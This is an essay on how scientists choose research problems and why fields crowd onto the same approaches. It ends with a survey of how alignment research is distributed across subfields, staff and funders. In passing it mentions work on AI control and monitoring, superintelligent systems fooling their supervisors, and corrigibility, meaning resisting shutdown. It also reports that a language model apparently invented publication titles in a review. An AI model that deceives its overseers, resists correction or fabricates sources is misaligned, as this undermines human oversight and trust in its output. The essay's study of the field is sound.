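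| Blocks world: how can programs understand English? | A simulated table | Fast, but only about the table | Loose | Failed | Knowledge nobody can list | Methods dropped |
| Neural networks: how can machines learn to recognise things? | Model neurons | Clear errors, no cure for them | Loose | Poor, then strong | Training several layers | Basis of today's AI |

Phage, the double helix, the extract, information theory and complexity paid off most directly. In all five, a stranger could check a result without first accepting anyone's general outlook. The chess and blocks programmers could also check their results, and faster than most, but they learned only whether a program had won a game or obeyed a command, and they wanted to understand thinking or language. The successful researchers also had good reason to believe that their checks bore on their questions.

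Eleven famous cases are useful for testing advice, but they can't show how often a kind of choice succeeds. If a rule would have kept researchers from working on phage or Shannon's theory, it needs at least an exception.

### Three pieces of standard advice

In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) defined an important problem as one for which you have a reasonable attack. He pointed out that nobody at Bell Laboratories worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He thought that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one. Delbrück did this when he saw that he could count phage and stopped working on fruit flies.

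Neural networks fit Hamming's rule badly. Nobody in 1970 had an attack on the middle layers, so by his definition the problem was unimportant until someone found one, but finding one required someone to work on the problem before then. Hamming's favourite example, Shannon's work on codes, also fits poorly. In Hamming's telling, Shannon did not know how to construct a good code, so he took a random one, got stuck, and then asked how well the average random code would do. Hamming calls this courage, but it is hard to call it a reasonable attack chosen in advance.

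Hamming also says he asked a table of chemists at lunch why they weren't working on the important problems in their field. One of them, Dave McCall, thanked him months later and went on to have a distinguished career. But McCall also told him, "I haven't changed my research," so the story is weak evidence about choosing problems.

The immunologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble" in a book review that Today in Science History dates to June 1964. He wrote that good scientists study "the most important problems they think they can solve", and that this was why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda of practical research (quoted in Taylor 1991, *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*).

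The structure of DNA fits this pattern, since Pauling had just shown how to solve a similar problem. Medawar thought that in the 1950s Oxford and Cambridge had produced more than twenty graduates as brilliant as Watson, but that Watson had one advantage over them, which was "something important to be clever about" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist*).

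P versus NP does not fit Medawar's view that a scientist's business is to solve problems and "not merely to grapple with them". Complexity theorists have worked on it since 1971 without solving it, and have built a field in the process. His rule also depends on what scientists *think* they can solve, and they can be wrong. Medawar himself twice spent two years trying to confirm a favourite hypothesis that turned out to be groundless.

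The physicist Steven Weinberg gave nearly the opposite advice, "go for the messes", in an essay that appears in *FGLS reading package*. He was thinking of particle physics in the 1960s, which theorists and experimenters later sorted out. Phage research before Delbrück was also a mess, while fruit-fly genetics was in good order. But cybernetics remained a mess. Delbrück could bring order to phage research because he had a way of counting, so following Weinberg's advice successfully still depends on following Hamming's.

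*How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009) plots problems by their feasibility, measured by something like the expected time to finish, and by the expected gain in knowledge. The researcher crosses out any problem that another one beats on both measures. The choice among the rest depends on the person. A new graduate student needs something easy, to gain confidence, while someone starting a laboratory may want a grand challenge that divides into smaller projects.

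For Delbrück in the late 1930s, phage was more feasible to study than the fruit fly's fourth chromosome and promised to teach him more, so it was the better choice on both axes of Alon's diagram. A student trained by Morgan would have found the chromosome easier, and Alon allows for this by making feasibility depend on the researcher's skills. But the diagram has no axis for whether what researchers learn from one problem will apply to others. Computer chess looked feasible, and its founders expected to learn a great deal about thinking, but that depended on whether what they learned from chess would apply to other kinds of thinking. In a young field, researchers may be unable to place a problem on the diagram even roughly.

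Alon and Medawar disagree about how much a scientist's own interest should count. Alon suggests that scientists ask themselves which problem they would choose if nobody else existed. Medawar, as Farnam Street quotes him, thought that "almost any problem is interesting if it is studied in sufficient depth", so he wanted scientists to choose problems whose answers matter. The comma-less code supports Medawar, since its inventors recommended it as a nice problem. Delbrück's private hope of finding a paradox supports Alon, because it led him to phage, but the same taste for hidden simplicity later led him to *Phycomyces*. Strong interest seems to keep people working but not to help them choose what to work on.

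### A simple system that keeps the difficulty

Delbrück chose the simplest organism he could find both times, so simplicity alone did not make phage a good choice. Phage also kept the difficulty he cared about, because a virus that produces a hundred offspring has to copy its genes. Winograd's table of blocks, by contrast, left out much of the difficulty of ordinary conversation, which comes from how much people need to know.

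*Phycomyces* senses light, but Robinson, in *Delbrück, Max*, judges that it had too little in common with animals to be very relevant to animal perception. It was also less simple to experiment on than it looked. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), the work began in 1953, but the group did not rule out one of the two most likely light-sensitive pigments until it had suitable mutants in the late 1970s.

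Researchers can test whether a method transfers by trying it early on something harder. In about 1950 a wealthy Californian with shingles, a viral disease, offered Caltech $100,000 for work on animal viruses. Delbrück recalled in the Caltech interviews that he and his colleagues knew nothing about the subject and were not impressed by the people who did. They sent Renato Dulbecco, a member of Delbrück's group, to visit other laboratories for three months. Dulbecco came back with a plan to count animal viruses by their plaques, as Ellis had counted phage. Everyone told him it wouldn't work, but it did. He later studied viruses that cause tumours and shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in medicine for that work. Ellis's funder had dropped phage because it was too far from cancer, and nobody at the time could have promised him that phage methods would help cancer research.

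Delbrück distrusted "a man with a technique in search of a problem", after hundreds of physicists had asked him where in biology they could use their spectroscopes. Dulbecco nearly fit that description, but his technique already worked on one kind of virus, and he had a definite way to test whether it worked on another.

### Wrong ideas that fail quickly

Watson and Crick's wrong models of DNA lasted days or weeks, while the comma-less code lasted five years. Crick was as willing to guess in 1956 as in 1953, but this time he had almost nothing to check his guess against.

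Researchers can also make a bad plan fail sooner by starting with the part least likely to work. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, an essay for alignment researchers, considers plans that succeed only if every part does. Suppose a plan has two parts that take a year each, one with a 90 per cent chance of success and one with a 10 per cent chance, and that researchers learn nothing about one by working on the other. The plan has a 9 per cent chance of success in either order. If they start with the easy part, they will spend an average of 12 + 0.9 × 12 = 22.8 months on the plan, because the easy part usually works and they go on to the hard one. The average falls to 12 + 0.1 × 12 = 13.2 months if they start with the hard part.

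A reader of the essay objected that people should first ask whether the hard part is solvable, and whether they could get most of the value without solving it. Coding theory supports the objection. Engineers needed 45 years to get close to Shannon's limit, but Hamming's modest code was useful from the start. The essay's arithmetic applies only when a partial solution is worth nothing.

With some good problems, researchers can't find out quickly whether their approach has failed. Max Perutz, who worked in the same Cambridge laboratory as Watson and Crick, recalls in *True Science* (London Review of Books) that the structure of haemoglobin took him 22 years. Hamming advised scientists to change area about every seven years. Had Perutz done so, he would have left less than a third of the way through.

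A quick refutation can also make people discard too much. Chemists could see that Gamow's diamonds were wrong, and Delbrück rejected them along with everyone else. But the chemistry gave no reason to doubt that the code followed simple rules. In the Caltech interviews, Delbrück said he had been very surprised to find that it did, and conceded that Gamow had come "relatively close to the truth".

### A quantity that other people can work on

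Once Shannon defined capacity, and Cobham and Edmonds defined efficiency as polynomial time, people who had never met could compare results and build on them. Hamming did something similar in his own work when he resolved never to solve another isolated problem "except as characteristic of a class". Karp's list of NP-complete problems led a whole field to treat problems as members of a class.

An article in Dr. Dobb's proposed using chess ratings to measure how far AI still was from its objectives. Channel capacity measured what a telephone company wants, which is to send more messages over a noisy line, but a chess rating was a proxy for intelligence that programmers could raise by buying a faster computer. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers lost interest in chess in the 1970s, when exhaustive search began to dominate. Many of them therefore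 noticed the problem long before Deep Blue won.

Polynomial time was an imperfect measure of practical speed, but this did little harm because users could time their own programs. A measure is safer when people outside the field have another way to check for improvement.

### A few people on the unpopular option

Some unpopular choices succeeded, but being in a minority is not evidence of being right. Avery and Hotchkiss kept purifying DNA while most geneticists took little notice, and a few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Both fields would have lost years without them. But Delbrück was also in a minority with *Phycomyces*, as were the second-order cyberneticists, who put the observer at the centre of their subject. Medawar warned young scientists that the strength of a conviction "has no bearing on whether it is true".

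The researchers who held minority views and turned out to be right could name the obstacle they faced. Hotchkiss had to rule out traces of protein, and Rosenblatt and Widrow needed a way to train the middle layers. The *Phycomyces* group had a list of fascinating behaviours but no comparable statement of what would answer their question. Researchers may never overcome even a well-defined obstacle, and they bear most of the loss if they fail, so this lesson is easier for a funder to follow than for a student.

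### What they could have known

Researchers could see many of the differences in the table at the time. Delbrück knew that phage reproduces in half an hour and that *Phycomyces* takes months. The coding theorists knew that schemes that contradicted one another had all produced the number 20. Winograd knew he had given his program a complete description of its world.

Other differences became clear only later. Delbrück hoped that studying phage would lead to new physics, but it did not. In *Science and the Stars*, published in the London Review of Books, Perutz writes that the physicists who followed Bohr's advice and helped found molecular biology "had to make do with the known laws of physics". When Delbrück won his Nobel Prize, Caltech described a "fairly direct line" from his early work with Ellis to the double helix. That line includes Hershey's tracer experiment, a kind of work from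 which Delbrück had expected little. In computing, no one in the 1960s could have foreseen that video games would pay for the chips that neural networks needed.

Some cases fall between these, where people had information and did not use it. Before he left Germany, Delbrück advised the physicist Lise Meitner, whose group was bombarding uranium with neutrons and finding too many new radioactive substances. He explained them as varieties of elements heavier than uranium, but the nuclei were splitting. In *How It Was*, Delbrück calls this "immensely stupid" and says that anyone who could add and subtract might have seen it. He also says that it occurred to nobody, but the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might break into large pieces. It is easier to argue that a researcher should have known something if someone said it at the time, as Noddack did for fission and Block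 did for neural networks.

### Questions to ask before committing

Alon does not let new members of his laboratory commit to a problem for three months, because a week spent choosing can save months or years of work. They could use the time to answer these questions:

- What result would show that the idea is wrong, and how soon could it arrive?
- What makes the real problem hard, and does the simple system still have that feature?
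- Which existing measurements must an answer fit, and how easily could a wrong answer fit them too?
- How could someone improve the measure of progress without getting closer to the goal?
- Which part of the plan is most likely to fail, and would anything useful be left if it did?
- Who knows the facts that this approach leaves out, and how often will they see the work?

Researchers should stop when they keep getting results in the simple system but keep postponing the test on the thing they set out to understand. They will notice the postponement more easily if they set a date for that test at the start. Before they leave, they can write down exactly which step they could not solve, as Rosenblatt did in 1962, so that anyone who later solves it will know the problem is worth reopening.

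## Why researchers crowd onto the same problems

A researcher can answer all of those questions sensibly and still pick a problem where one more person makes almost no difference, because everyone else gave the same answers. Crowding means that more researchers work on a problem or method than is best for the field as a whole. It can happen even if nobody is lazy or following a fashion.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

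In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models, and everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays. Because they are all rational, they all use X-rays, and they "are still working on the problem." The search for the structure of DNA was similar, except that researchers used both methods, with Franklin using X-ray crystallography while Watson and Crick built models.

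To put numbers on it, suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and they are never both right. If an approach is right, each person on it has a 40 per cent chance of finding the answer, so n people all fail with probability 0.6ⁿ. With n people on A, the chance that somebody finds the answer is

0.7 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

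If all ten people work on A, the more likely approach, the field has a 0.70 chance of success. The tenth person on A adds only 0.3 percentage points to that chance, but would have added 12 points as the first person on B.

Kitcher compared his high-minded chemists with a community of "ruthless egoists" who want only the prize. If those on the winning approach share the credit equally, each researcher's expected credit is the chance that their approach succeeds, divided by the number of people working on it.

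| People on A | People on B | Field's chance of success | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 7.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.81 | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.92 | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.93 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.92 | 12.9% | 5.5% |

When all ten researchers are on A, one of them can raise their expected credit from 7.0 to 12.0 per cent by moving to B. A second then gains by following, from 7.7 to 9.6 per cent. A third stays on A, because moving would lower their expected credit from 8.6 to 7.8 per cent. Neither of the two on B would gain by going back, so the split of eight and two is stable. It gives the field a 0.88 chance of success, compared with 0.70 when all ten are on A, but the best split is six and four, which gives a chance of 0.93.

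The egoists don't reach the best split because they can get credit for successes that would have happened without them. The eighth person on A raises the field's chance of success by less than one percentage point but gets an eighth of any credit from A. A third person on B would raise that chance by more than four points.

Scientists usually give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, rather than sharing it equally. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explained this rule as a way of distributing researchers, since a second discovery of the same thing brings society little extra benefit. If everyone on an approach is equally likely to finish first, each has the same expected credit as under equal sharing, so the rule leads to the same split of eight and two.

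### What the result depends on

Whether a field should split up depends mostly on how quickly each extra person's contribution shrinks. If each person had only a 5 per cent chance of finding the answer, the tenth person on A would still add more to the chance of success than the first on B. Putting all ten on A would then be best, with a 28 per cent chance of success, compared with 24 per cent for six and four. Kitcher shows that if n people succeed with probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where k measures how quickly the chance of success rises with effort, a community of N people should divide only if ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN. Here p₁ and p₂ are the values of p for the more and less promising approaches. A field should therefore spread out when it has many people, when a few of them can test an approach fairly thoroughly, or when the rival approaches look about equally promising.

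In the example, one person can make a useful start on B. Suppose instead that one person has no chance of solving B, but two or more have the same chance as before. Then nobody will switch from A to B alone, although two people who switched together would each raise their expected credit from 7.0 to 9.6 per cent. Kitcher's remedy is to have a laboratory director move a whole group of students at once. Delbrück's summer course brought enough people into phage research.

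The example also leaves out what researchers gain along the way. Suppose that work on A reliably produces a publishable paper worth as much to its author as 6 per cent of the final credit, while work on B produces nothing unless it succeeds. Staying on A with nine others is now worth 13.0 per cent, against 12.0 per cent for moving to B. With this small, safe reward available, everyone stays on A, the field's chance of success falls back to 0.70, and the whole benefit of competition for the prize is lost.

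Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a right answer. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field often can't, so they give credit to work that their colleagues find convincing or can use. An approach with many supporters has more people to cite and hire its newcomers, so joining it may raise a researcher's expected credit. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Felipe Romero raises the related objection that the priority rule discourages people from repeating one another's experiments. If some celebrated findings are false, the rule rewards mistakes and gives researchers little reason to look for them. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself studied how the rule can fail and considered several ways that one research programme could end up with far more people than is best.

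Disagreement reduces crowding. If four of the ten researchers believed that B was the better bet, the field would split six and four without a planner or a prize. Kuhn made this point in the 1970s. Disagreement should protect young fields in particular, because their members disagree so much, but only for as long as they continue to disagree.

### Agreeing too early

In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he used a stain that showed them poorly. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and studied stomach acid instead. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea only in the early 1980s, and won the 2005 Nobel Prize for it.

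The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this episode to motivate a model of how groups learn, published in two versions in 2007 and 2010. In the 2007 version, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time, though they can't rule out that the new one works only 49.9 per cent of the time. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then sees their own results and those of certain colleagues. The old drug's success rate is known, so only prescribing the new one produces new information.

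A doctor who is 55 per cent confident in the new drug tries it on 1,000 patients. If 474 or fewer recover, the doctor's confidence drops below 50 per cent. This happens by chance about one time in twenty, even though the drug is better. When everyone sees everyone else's results, an unlucky run can lead the whole group to abandon the drug at once, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor sees the results of only two neighbours, agreed more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better drug.

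*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 runs of the model for each of many settings. The ring had a notable advantage only with few researchers, small batches of data and a tiny difference between the drugs. Otherwise it only slowed learning. A pre-paradigmatic field could well fall within that range, since it has few researchers, little data and rival approaches that are hard to tell apart. But its members can't measure how much the approaches differ until they do the research. Larger batches of data also protect a group, without anyone having to ignore a colleague's results.

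### Followers and mavericks

Researchers can also crowd onto the same problems because they imitate each other. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is a way of studying the topic, and its height is the importance of what a researcher would learn there. Two hills rise from a flat plain, and researchers know the height only of squares that they or others have visited. Some researchers, called controls, ignore everyone else and try to move uphill. Followers prefer squares that others have visited, while mavericks avoid them.

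Mavericks did far better than the others in these simulations, and a few of them seemed to prompt the followers to explore more. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills that the group explored from 17 to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture was ideal, since mavericks cost more to support.

Much of this came from programming errors. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson read the original code and found that followers moved to a visited square if it was at least as high as their own, when they should have moved only if it was higher. A follower alone on the plain therefore took one step, returned to the square it had just left, and kept moving between the two forever. The controls stood still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground.

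| Groups of ten | Original runs: groups that found both peaks | Average steps needed | Corrected runs: groups that found both peaks | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

In the corrected runs, mavericks no longer stimulated followers. A hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the hills alone and 21 per cent when they shared the grid with 50 mavericks. Alexander and colleagues argue that whether a mixture of strategies helps depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for a real science. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed other modelling choices and built a landscape in which a mixture does help under some conditions. These models are a poor basis for deciding how many mavericks a field should fund.

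### What biomedical researchers choose

Real publication records are more informative, though they leave out projects that failed. For "Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies" (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans studied 6.4 million biomedical and chemical abstracts. They built a network of chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same abstract, and checked whether each new paper added a link. More than 60 per cent did not. Those that did were more likely to be highly cited, but the researchers estimated that this didn't make up for the greater risk of publishing nothing. In terms of the example, most people stay on approach A because it is more likely to give them a paper.

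In "Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery" (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and Evans, with Ian Foster, then asked how well such choices serve the field. They inferred from 30 years of papers and patents that researchers typically stay close to well-studied molecules, and found that this strategy had become more conservative over time. They compared it with thousands of alternatives in simulations on part of the real network of links between molecules. The cautious strategy was efficient when few links were known, but once many were known, researchers would have found the rest much faster by taking more risks and publishing their failures. Caution may therefore do less harm in young fields than in mature ones. But the simulations count links, and a link between two obscure molecules may be worth less than another fact about insulin.

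Growth can make concentration worse. In "Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (2021), Johan Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 per cent received 1.5 per cent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, their share was 5.7 per cent. The list of most-cited papers also hardly changed from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans think that readers with too many papers to read fall back on the famous ones they already know. But researchers could keep citing the same classics while working on quite different problems.

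The best evidence that established researchers hold newcomers back comes from studying what happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their specialities with those of similar scientists who lived. Nobody chose when these scientists died, so the deaths probably caused any differences that followed. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more. These newcomers drew on different literature, and an unusual number of their papers became highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had been editing journals or sitting on grant panels, so outsiders had apparently stayed away without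 being formally kept out.

"The Pivot Penalty in Research" (2025), by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, found that the further researchers moved from their own earlier work, the less impact the new work had. This penalty has grown over the past five decades. A researcher in the example who knows how to work on A would therefore be less likely to succeed on B than their enthusiasm for it might suggest, and may still be right to stay on A even if they can see that it is overcrowded.

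### Whether AI tools narrow the search

AI tools could make crowding worse by attracting researchers to problems with plenty of data. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify papers that apply AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The study also mapped the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of this map than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, so researchers who gathered around a popular result built less on each other's work.

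The availability of data fitted best among the explanations that Hao and colleagues examined. A topic's earlier impact and its priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. This looks like the streetlight effect, and Hao and colleagues also use the image of a lamp post. But the difference is small, at less than 5 per cent, and it is between two groups of papers, one of which makes up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Most of the AI papers used methods older than language models, which became common only in the last few years of the data.

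*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) looks more favourable to AI. It found that papers using AI contained more new combinations of ideas and received more citations, especially those that adapted AI to the needs of their own field. The two studies are compatible, because a thousand papers could each count as novel for combining a new algorithm with an old data set, yet together cover a narrower range of topics than a thousand ordinary papers. Neither study can rule out that ambitious researchers adopted AI sooner than others.

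### When a crowd is useful

Concentration can also be the right policy, as it was when the phage group agreed to work on seven viruses. Extra people improve an approach when they bring tools that everyone working on it can use, whereas in the example each person only added another independent try. Weisberg and Muldoon note that followers can borrow techniques, equipment and background research, while mavericks have to provide most of these themselves.

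Researchers who work on the same problem also find each other's mistakes. The errors in the landscape model went uncorrected in print for six years, until three people worked on a problem that already seemed solved. Rosenstock and colleagues likewise re-examined Zollman's work. A planner who wanted only new topics would have assigned all six researchers to other problems. Even Hao and colleagues grant that overlapping work may help researchers replicate and extend results.

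Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the arrangements that keep several theories alive can also delay agreement on one that works. For example, patients go without a good drug while some doctors resist it. A field therefore needs people to spread out at first and converge later, with no clear signal of when to switch.

The effects of crowding depend on what the researchers share. The phage workers used the same materials, which made their results comparable. Nearly all the chess programmers of the 1970s took the same approach to the problem, so they would all fail together if it was wrong. Shared materials can still cause researchers to miss things, as the phage workers missed dormant viruses by concentrating on the seven phages, but one small group working on something else, like Lwoff's in Paris, can be enough to bring them back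 to attention.

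## Where alignment researchers work now

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so anyone looking for crowding in the field has to rely on papers, staff lists and surveys. Most of the available figures cover AI safety, which is broader than alignment because it also includes stopping people from misusing AI. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, AI safety research has no authoritative journal, no category in the main research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

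### Three conferences, 2019 to 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (July 2026) is the largest count. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

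The model found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total. The conferences accepted nine in 2019 and 999 in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet met. The number of accepted papers of all kinds more than quadrupled over the same period, so safety's share grew more slowly than its numbers, from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent. About three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals mostly reflect recent choices.

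| Subfield | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain behaviour from a network's internal workings | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 286 | 12.3% |
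| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems whose work people can't easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could do serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watch models for bad behaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Agent foundations | Work out what agents and goals are | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | Get safe work from a model that may be hostile | 9 | 0.4% |
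| Seven others | | 123 | 5.3% |

The four largest subfields account for 73 per cent of the safety papers. A common way to summarise such a distribution is to square each share and add up the results:

0.282² + 0.196² + 0.128² + … ≈ 0.16

This sum is the chance that two papers picked at random belong to the same subfield. It would be 1 if every paper were in one subfield, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if all 17 subfields were the same size. With k equal subfields the sum is 1/k, so the conference papers are about as concentrated as they would be in six equal subfields.

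That figure depends heavily on how the categories are drawn. Merging adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which are closely related, would reduce the figure from six to about five, while splitting interpretability into three equal parts would raise it to nine. The boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is also unclear, especially between interpretability and explainability. If the language model had classified 201 of the interpretability papers as explainability, alignment training would be the largest subfield.

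Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring started from almost nothing.

Much safety research never reaches these conferences because people publish it as workshop papers, preprints, company reports or blog posts. Control is an extreme case. It had nine conference papers in more than seven years, while a review that included informal publications listed 22 pieces of work on it from a single year.

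### Research agendas and their staff

That review, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers the 12 months through November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas and estimates how many people work full-time on most of them. The table gives a selection.

| Agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 | Over 100 |
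| Sparse coding, which breaks a network's activity into simpler features | 44 | 50–100 |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | Over 100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Adjusting models during and after their main training | 18 | Over 500 |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form and share concepts | 10 | 1–10 |
| Safeguards around a running model | 6 | Over 100 |
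| Learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 6 | 3 |

Safeguards and the learning-theoretic agenda each have six outputs, but safeguards has more than 30 times as many staff. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of effort, particularly for work inside companies. Many of the people who train commercial models to behave well publish little about it. Arb Research notes that a large part of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in the 60-page documents released with its models, which would not be included in a count of conference papers.

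The review's lists contain about 770 entries in total, with some papers appearing more than once. Interpretability accounts for 26 per cent of them, close to its 28 per cent share at the conferences, which is some evidence that neither method badly distorts its size. Agent foundations accounts for about 1 per cent in both. But the review has separate headings for eight neighbouring kinds of theory, such as natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. Together with agent foundations, they make up 8 per cent of the entries, so estimates of how much theoretical work the field does depend heavily on which headings are counted.

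The staffing figures are rough, with ranges like 5 to 50. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. They tried to include early work that is hard to explain, but admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about. This matters for any argument about the streetlight effect, because a survey that captures mostly legible work will make a field look as if it does mostly legible work, whether or not it does.

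A reader from AE Studio, one of the groups in the review, found that three of the group's listed outputs had correct links but nonexistent titles, and that a listed critique seemed not to exist. The reader suspected that a language model had invented them and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The entry now shows the real titles. Invented publications change the counts, unlike wrong titles on correct links, so small differences in the counts between agendas mean little.

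The search favoured researchers already in the field. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the compilers collected preprints that used the phrases "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", everything by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two online forums. This search could easily miss researchers who do relevant work but call it something else. There may be many of them, since only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text had a link to a known safety organisation or funder.

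The size of the field depends on whom one includes. A tally of 68 safety organisations in September 2025 found about 620 full-time technical staff, of whom 85 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on alignment training (adjusting models to behave well), mostly at the large companies. Both figures can be right only if the tally excluded most of these people as not being safety researchers. If they are included, alignment training is by far the largest part of the field, well ahead of interpretability.

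### Which problems the agendas address

The review's compilers also judged which research agendas would, if they succeeded, help with 13 deep problems that one school of thought considers central to alignment. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 29 agendas for the problem that goals learned in training may lead to unintended behaviour in new situations. It lists 26, including some of the same ones, that would help stop a superintelligent system from fooling its human supervisors.

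Only six agendas address corrigibility, the problem of making a capable system accept correction or shutdown when resisting would help it reach its goal. Five of them have staffing estimates, totaling 13 to 45 people, well below the estimate for safeguards alone. No agenda addresses the worry that any plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complicated for people to check.

These numbers depend on the compilers' guesses about what each agenda could achieve, and on a list of problems that many researchers would have drawn up differently. Someone who expects AI systems to accept correction fairly easily will not be alarmed by the six. Still, the numbers show that the field's attention is uneven across problems as well as methods, which the conference data cannot show.

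### Who pays

Software also searched the conference papers' acknowledgments for funders on a prepared list. It found that 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, also paid for Arb Research's review, one of the main overviews of the field.

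A funder in that position can influence which problems a whole field works on with a single call for proposals. The funder's 2025 call covered 21 areas of technical safety, with $40 million available. Whether this narrows the field depends on how varied those areas are. A single large funder can deliberately support neglected work, as Kitcher's laboratory director does by moving a whole group of students at once. But if it overlooks an approach, few others can fund that approach instead.

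The 120 papers are still only about 5 per cent of the total. Acknowledgments also list funders but not amounts, so a small travel grant counts as much as several years of salaries. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, but spending inside companies hardly appears because researchers don't list their employers as funders. Safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at the five large AI companies that Arb Research compared.

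Governments have begun to pay for work that neither companies nor conferences favour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project to widen the field. In its review, Arb Research also lists the institute as a funder of the learning-theoretic agenda and as the only funder of work on asymptotic guarantees, which tries to prove that a safety method would succeed if it had enough data and computing power. Arb Research estimates that five to ten people work on such proofs.

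### What experts would fund

Surveys let us compare what researchers do with what they think deserves more work. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 515 researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 technical areas, and 53 responded. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. *Expert Survey* ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings by the product of their average importance and tractability scores, each out of 5.

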